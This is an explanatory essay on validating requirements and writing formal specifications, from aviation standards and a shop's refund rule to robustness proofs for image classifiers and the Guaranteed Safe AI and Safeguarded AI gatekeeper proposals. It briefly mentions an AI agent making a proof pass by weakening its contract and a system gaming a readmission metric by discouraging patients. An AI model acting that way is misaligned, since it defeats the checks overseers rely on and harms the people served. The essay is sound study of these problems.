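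Under ARP4754A, validation should show that requirements are complete and correct. In their report for the FAA, *Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes*, Boeing's DeSalvo and Fogarty (2016) observe that aircraft software generally does exactly what its designers intended, and that problems usually come from flawed requirements. In one case, experts reviewed the time allowed for a handover between the flight controls and the autopilot and judged it correct. A test of an extreme case, with one engine out on an upward-sloping runway, then showed that the time was too long.

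Leonardo's validation records resemble the refund record. For each requirement, Turco and colleagues list its status, the validation methods, the reasons and evidence, whether it is an assumption, and how serious a failure would be. The records have no separate entry for rejected readings, although the reasons could include them. The engineers also reviewed requirements grouped by function, which makes gaps and contradictions easier to see. For the shop, that would mean reviewing the approval rule together with the rules on returns and refund limits.

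DO-178C is the corresponding standard for aircraft software, and DO-333 is its supplement on formal methods (RTCA, *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A*, 2011). In 2010, Brown, Delseny and colleagues described the draft supplement in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*. To guard against mistranslation, the draft required developers to show by review or analysis that each formal statement was a "conservative representation of the informal requirement". Developers also had to describe and justify every assumption behind the formal analysis.

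"Conservative" most naturally means that the formal version may be stricter than the requirement but not weaker. The strictest of the eight refund readings requires approval before a refund on any order totalling $500 or more. A program that follows it never skips an approval that another reading requires. This reading would be sensible if the owner couldn't be reached, but it would also delay some refunds that she wants to pay immediately.

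Brown and colleagues warn that a proof can't guarantee that nobody has forgotten a requirement. The draft therefore called for developers to show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition and an input condition for every output. If they couldn't, they had to measure which parts of the code their tests exercised, since unexercised code can point to a missing requirement. The refund contract passes the first check because ↔ determines the result for every input. A contract that applied the limit to each refund would also pass, so this kind of completeness doesn't protect against a misreading.

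NASA asks its software projects to confirm with stakeholders that requirements are correct, complete, clear and consistent. Its guidance also covers implied requirements, such as "the system should do X before Y". Approval before payment is an implied requirement that is missing from the owner's sentence.

Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, bases this check on threats. The developer writes a Security Target, which sets out the threats, the assumptions about the product's surroundings and the security requirements, and explains how they fit together. An independent evaluator then examines it. For the refund program, an obvious threat would be that a clerk splits a large refund to avoid approval. Asking how the contract prevents this would expose the per-refund reading.

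These standards require someone to compare the formal version with the original and leave evidence that an outsider can inspect, but none of them can establish what the customer meant.

### When the requirement changes

Suppose the owner later writes, "From 1 March the limit is 750 dollars." That sentence is ambiguous too. If a customer ordered in February and asks for a $600 refund in March, whether the new limit applies could depend on the date of the order or the date of the refund. The reviewer needs to know which date the owner means before anybody edits the contract. Lahiri points out that the intent behind a change includes existing behaviour as well as the new instruction. The owner presumably still wants approval before payment, although her second message doesn't repeat it.

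A change elsewhere can break an assumption even if the contract stays the same. DeSalvo and Fogarty describe how one system might start accepting temperature readings that differ by up to 10 °C while a connected system still relies on a limit of 1 °C. The combination can fail even if each system meets its own requirements. They recommend analysing how each change affects connected systems, performance and safety. If the shop starts accepting euros, a reader can see immediately from the acceptance record that the refund contract needs to be checked again.

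Proofs can also stop working when nothing in the program has changed. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes code he had proved correct seven years earlier, which a newer version of the prover could no longer verify. He expected the repair to take several days, but an AI agent did it in about an hour with a few hints. This is a single success, and Ochem works for AdaCore, which sells the tools. An agent that can edit everything could also make a proof pass by weakening the contract. It should be free to change hints to the prover, but the reviewer should check any change to the contract.

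### Monitoring the program in use

Some contracts can be checked while the program runs. Lahiri notes that such checks cover every execution in production, but slow the program down and detect a violation only when it occurs. They help catch faults outside the proof, such as a compiler bug. They can't reveal that a contract misstates what the user meant, because they test the program against that same contract.

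Monitoring should therefore use information that the contract doesn't. Every night, the shop could add up each order's refunds from its bank records and flag totals above $500 without an earlier approval. This would catch the refunds that the two clerks requested at the same moment, as well as refunds that another system never reported to the program.

It can also keep monitoring the rejected readings. The program can log each refund that requires approval under the contract but wouldn't under the per-refund reading, and the owner can review a few of these each month. If she thinks one didn't need a manager's approval, either her first answer was wrong or she has changed her mind. The logged refunds are much more informative than a random sample.

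Even an explicit rule for users doesn't make an assumption safe. In another of DeSalvo and Fogarty's cases, the designers of an autopilot assumed that pilots wouldn't move the controls while it was engaged. The flight manual told pilots not to, but some did. The shop should likewise check whether managers really read refunds before approving them. If a manager approves 200 refunds in a minute, the program still meets its contract, but the owner doesn't get what she wanted from the rule.

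### When a full specification isn't worth the cost

A small shop may make only a dozen refunds a year that exceed $500. Having the owner read a monthly list of them would cost much less than a proof, and a mistake would probably cost a few hundred dollars. For a company that makes thousands of automatic refunds an hour, one wrong rule could lose a lot of money before anybody saw a list.

Lahiri describes a range of options between these extremes. The one that takes the least work is a few tests at the points where the request is most likely to be misunderstood. Conditions that the program checks as it runs take more, and a full specification with a proof covering every input takes the most. The small shop could stop at the six example cases in the table above. The questions about split refunds, exactly $500 and late approval are worth asking with or without a proof, because an unproved program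 can implement the wrong reading just as easily.

Even aircraft developers don't have to formalize every requirement. The draft that Brown and colleagues describe let them formalize some and handle the rest by ordinary review and testing, though it required some testing in every case. The shop could likewise prove the payment rule and try out the wording of its refund emails on customers.

A full specification is also not worth writing while the owner is still changing the rule every week, or when the requirement has no sharp boundary, as with "be generous to loyal customers". In either case, a formula would make a temporary guess look settled. For some software, it isn't clear what the formula should describe. Lahiri asks what a postcondition would mean for a machine-learning pipeline, where nobody can write down the right output for every input.

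## Specifying robustness and safety for learned systems

A *learned system* gets its behaviour from examples instead of written rules. Developers often use one because nobody can write the rules, which also makes it hard to write a specification. There is no agreed formula for which pictures show a cat or which advice is harmful. Researchers therefore verify a simpler property and hope it is close enough to what people mean.

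### Pictures within a fixed distance

An image classifier is a function f that gives each picture a label, such as "3". The property researchers usually verify is *robustness*, which means that small changes to a picture x don't change its label. For a chosen distance ε,

∀x′: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε → f(x′) = f(x).

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two pictures, often measured as the largest change in any pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If ε is 0.4, every pixel may become up to 0.4 lighter or darker, all at the same time.

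What people want is closer to this, where O(x) is the label that people would give:

∀x′: O(x′) = O(x) → f(x′) = f(x).

No verifier can check the second property, because O is people's judgement and not a formula. Neither property implies the other.

Requiring a classifier to keep the same label for every picture within a small distance of the original is too weak, because it ignores harmless changes outside that distance. Suppose a picture 28 pixels wide has a thin white vertical stroke through the middle. Rotating it by 10 degrees moves a point on the stroke 10 pixels from the centre about 1.7 pixels sideways. Some white pixels turn black, so the distance, measured as the largest change in any pixel, is about 1, the maximum possible. People see the same stroke, but the specification allows the classifier to give the rotated picture any label.

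The property is also too strong if a change within the allowed distance turns the picture into something else. A classifier that labels the new picture correctly violates the property, so a proof that a classifier satisfies it is also a proof that the classifier mislabels the new picture.

A classifier that labels every picture "3" satisfies the robustness property for every ε. Researchers guard against this by counting only the test pictures whose label is both correct and provably stable.

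Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that choosing a better ε can't remove both errors unless the distance matches human judgement. If it did, every picture of a 3 would be closer to every other 3 than to any other digit. A classifier could then be perfect with only one labelled picture of each digit, by giving each new picture the label of the nearest example. Finding the right distance is therefore as hard as the task the classifier was meant to learn.

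### A certified classifier that people disagreed with

Tramèr and colleagues tested a published classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The classifier's developers had proved that, for at least 87% of the test pictures, it gives the right label after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel.

For each of 100 test pictures, a program searched for a similar picture of a different digit. It rotated and shifted the candidates slightly to line them up with the original, picked the closest, and used it to alter the original within the limit of 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 pictures by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The middle column shows how often at least 70% of them agreed on a digit different from the original.

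| Altered pictures | People agreed on a new digit | Classifier agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 made by the program | 37% | 63% |
| 50 made by hand | 88% | 12% |

The paper's introduction gives 60% instead of 63%, but the detailed results support 63%. The classifier kept the original label on 96% of the program's pictures, as expected from the proof. Its errors were mainly on pictures that people no longer gave the original label. The 12% figure is about what guessing among ten digits would achieve.

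Making classifiers more robust in the formal sense made this problem worse. On the program's pictures that people relabelled, an ordinary classifier agreed with people 51% of the time, while one designed for robustness agreed only 8% of the time. Even training for distances below 0.1 increased such mistakes. Adding slightly rotated and shifted pictures to the training data helped, but classifiers trained for large distances still did worse than the ordinary one.

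A distance of 0.4 is extreme. At 0.5, the halfway point between any two pictures lies within the distance of both, so no classifier could be robust around both a 3 and a 5. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image task on which classifiers were robust to such large changes. They argue that photographs have the same problem. In one example, they measure distance by adding up the changes across all pixels, and replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the picture as much as noise that nobody would notice.

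Some verifiers can check a range of rotations directly, which deals with the tilted stroke. But somebody still has to list the harmless changes and set a limit for each, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9. A robustness proof for a small perturbation bound ε is useful against an attacker who adds faint noise, provided that its users say what the classifier is robust to instead of just calling it "robust".

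### Specifying outcomes instead of labels

Developers can sometimes specify safety without defining the right label. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that engineers can specify safety for a whole self-driving car even if they can't specify correct object detection. A rule that the car must not hit anyone doesn't require a definition of what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, but a proof that the car follows the rule must account for how often the camera system misses a pedestrian.

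Their proposal applies this idea to AI systems in general. It has three parts:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, such as how quickly a car stops on a wet road.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

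The world model corresponds to the environment assumptions in Zave and Jackson's rule, and the guarantee depends on it in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. For δ = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

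They grade safety specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The last column below, which is not part of their scale, shows who would decide what a word such as "harm" means.

| Level | Safety specification | Who decides what "harm" means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nobody |
| 1 | People judge the system by intuition | Those people, case by case |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system that nobody can inspect | The AI system |
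| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for a few properties that are easy to express | The writers, who can often avoid the word |
| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks link some terms to the real world | Partly the networks' training |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people check | The reviewers |
| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for safety as a whole | The writers |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | Everyone, somehow |

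At level 2, the requirement's meaning depends on a model's default interpretation. At level 4, a network that recognizes "harm" is a classifier, so it can make the same kinds of errors as a digit classifier. A proof that the system never does anything the network classifies as harmful would therefore give little assurance about harms the network misses.

### Defining harm

To turn "never harm anyone" into a formula, the writer needs definitions of harm and of causing it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention existing theories of both but accept that neither is easy to formalize in general. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme on this approach, suggests comparing the system's action with doing nothing. One version of such a rule is

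P(harm | action) ≤ P(harm | no action) + β,

where β is the extra risk that people are willing to accept. This formula makes the comparison and the limit explicit, but "harm" is still undefined. Suppose a hospital has an AI system that recommends treatments, and the requirement is that it must not harm patients. The examples below are invented.

| Open choice | One reading | Another reading | Distinguishing example |
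|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with what | No treatment | The best available treatment | A drug that cures the patient but causes a rash that another drug would avoid |
| How likely | Never | At most 1 patient in 1,000 | A vaccine that makes 1 patient in 100,000 seriously ill |
| Whose harm | The patient's | Anyone's | An antibiotic that cures the patient but helps resistant bacteria spread |
| Who judges | The patient | The doctor | A painkiller that the patient wants despite its side effects |

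A hospital could settle each of these ordinary ambiguities. But "harm" is also vague. Dalrymple and colleagues say that in some borderline cases, people disagree about whether somebody has been harmed at all.

A specification writer could use a measurable substitute for the intended goal, such as the number of patients who return to hospital within a month. But a capable system may lower that number without helping patients, for example by discouraging them from coming back. Training systems on rewards has the same weakness.

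Another approach is to infer what people want from their choices, but many explanations can fit the same choices. Suppose a person always prefers tea to coffee and coffee to nothing. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit these preferences, and so do 100, 1 and 0. Now suppose the system can either serve coffee for certain or take a gamble with a 40% chance of getting tea and a 60% chance of getting nothing. Under the first scores, the gamble is worth 0.8 and coffee is worth 1, so the system should serve coffee. Under the second, the gamble is worth 40, so it should take the gamble. Asking the person about the gamble would show which of these scores fits better, which watching more choices between tea and coffee can't do.

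Some of the proposal's examples are much closer to a formal specification than others. For translating C to Rust, the new program must be equivalent to the old one and free of listed kinds of security flaw. For a household robot, the example includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which is a requirement but not yet a formal specification.

### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such guarantees won't be available soon for the dangers that matter most. A proof covers a mathematical model, not the world. For example, engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but this didn't prove that the lander would land. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only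 from 50% to about 40%.

Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the models. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds considers the biological proposals far beyond present science. He supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work.

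Dickson's best example for specifications is misinformation. A genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people, so a rule that a chatbot must state only true things would be too weak. Whether a message misleads anyone depends on where it ends up and who reads it.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* says that it is much easier to specify what a program should do than to specify that it won't damage anything else. For example, a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To rule this out without forbidding all contact with other computers, the specification would have to describe bugs that nobody has found.

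Supporters reply that much of this criticism targets broader claims than they make. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest early uses such as machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesizers that can't make certain pathogens. Specifying a synthesizer that refuses everything on a fixed list doesn't require simulating a human body. The list could omit something dangerous, but biologists can read it and add to it. Omohundro, a co-author of the paper, says in the same discussion that he mainly wants to protect infrastructure, for instance by proving that hardware doesn't leak secret keys. Martínez Suñé notes that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because a specification can set a maximum probability of harm.

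Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers the objection about models. A world model doesn't have to be exact as long as it includes everything that can really happen. It might state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. Let W be the set of runs that can happen in reality, M the runs the model allows, and A the runs the specification accepts. If

W ⊆ M ⊆ A,

then every real run meets the specification, even though M also contains runs that never happen. A robot that might need anywhere from 2 to 6 metres to stop is safe 7 metres from a person, whatever the exact distance.

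It is hard to find an M that is wide enough to be true and narrow enough for the proof to succeed. For a braking robot, engineers can measure the range. For people's reactions to a persuasive chatbot, a model that allowed every possible reaction would be true, but almost nothing could be proved from it. Commenters on Ammann's post raised this problem. One asked her how anyone would write a safe bound on human psychology, or specify that an AI system won't exploit it. Another dismissed the idea that useful bounds of this kind are feasible.

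Ammann also recommends monitors that switch to a simpler backup system when observations stop fitting the model. These monitors can catch errors in M but, like the run-time checks on the refund contract, cannot catch errors in the specification.

Writers can also make A deliberately strict, so that it accepts only runs that are clearly safe. Dalrymple and colleagues mention requiring that a system have no incentive to influence the outside world. Such a rule would exclude most useful work, though the loss may be small in a narrow domain. For example, a robot that always stays two metres from people can still clean a warehouse, but it can't help someone out of bed.

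Dalrymple and colleagues expect people to check specifications with help from AI systems, which they suggest could criticize a specification and produce cases on which two candidate specifications differ. As with ordinary software, somebody still has to judge those cases.

### What Safeguarded AI had shown by late 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple led it first, followed by Ammann. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check other systems' actions against a world model and a safety specification. ARIA's *Funded projects* states that success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper works in a safety-critical domain.

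In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would develop methods for giving AI systems numerical safety guarantees. By November, ARIA's programme had cancelled an £18 million effort to develop specialized AI for the gatekeeper. According to an interview published by ARIA (2025), it did so because it expected general AI progress to supply many of the needed abilities anyway. The programme later also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems.

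According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now concentrates on tools for AI-assisted verification and on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects. The page describes one physical application in some detail, a project on medicine supply chains. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models and started working with companies. This work is useful preparation for writing a specification, but the page reports no measured result from a gatekeeper controlling a physical system.

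Ammann's 2026 plan attributes the change to unexpectedly fast AI progress and the declining prospects of an international agreement on gatekeepers, so the change doesn't show that the original idea was impossible. But it moves the work towards software, where specifications are easiest to write and verification already has a track record. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood prolonged attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter. The British programme runs until the end of 2027, so it may still produce evidence about harder cases.

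### Which checks carry over

Most checks that need only the specification and the system still work, at least in principle.

| Check | Image classifier | "The system must not cause harm" |
|---|---|---|
| Would a useless system pass? | Exposes a rule that accepts the same label for every picture | Exposes a rule that a system can satisfy by never acting |
| Can the condition arise? | Exposes a rule about pictures that no camera produces | Exposes a world model that no real situation fits |
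| Comparing formalizations | Finds pictures that one distance includes and another leaves out | Finds cases on which two definitions of harm differ, if both use the same world model |
| Back-translation | Can explain ε, but not what every picture within it looks like | Can explain written rules, but not what a neural network has learned to call harm |
| Asking about examples | People can label most pictures at a glance | People may disagree, or may not know enough to judge |

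Ordinary people can agree on the label for nearly every picture of a digit. In Tramèr and colleagues' study, all of the evaluators gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered pictures, but they disagreed on some of the altered ones. No label is right for those pictures, so a specification can let the classifier answer "unclear".

A shop owner can decide what the rule in her refund program means. A warehouse operator can do the same for its robots, and a patient can often say which side effects she accepts. A chatbot that talks to millions of people has no single user who can decide what its specification means. Its developer can choose a definition of harm, but the people the chatbot affects may never have agreed to that definition, and some of them never use the chatbot.

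Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set the acceptable risks through collective deliberation. Ammann's plan includes research on how to collect and combine the preferences of everyone affected. The simplest way to combine them is to forbid whatever any group objects to, but this quickly becomes restrictive. If ten groups each reject a different random tenth of the possible behaviours, only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, remain. A vote would leave more behaviours available but overrule some groups' objections.

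Either procedure can produce a rule precise enough to verify. A hospital could have its patients and doctors vote on how much risk a treatment may carry, and a verifier could then check the AI system against that limit. A patient who wanted a lower limit would still be right to say that the system doesn't do what she meant by "safe".
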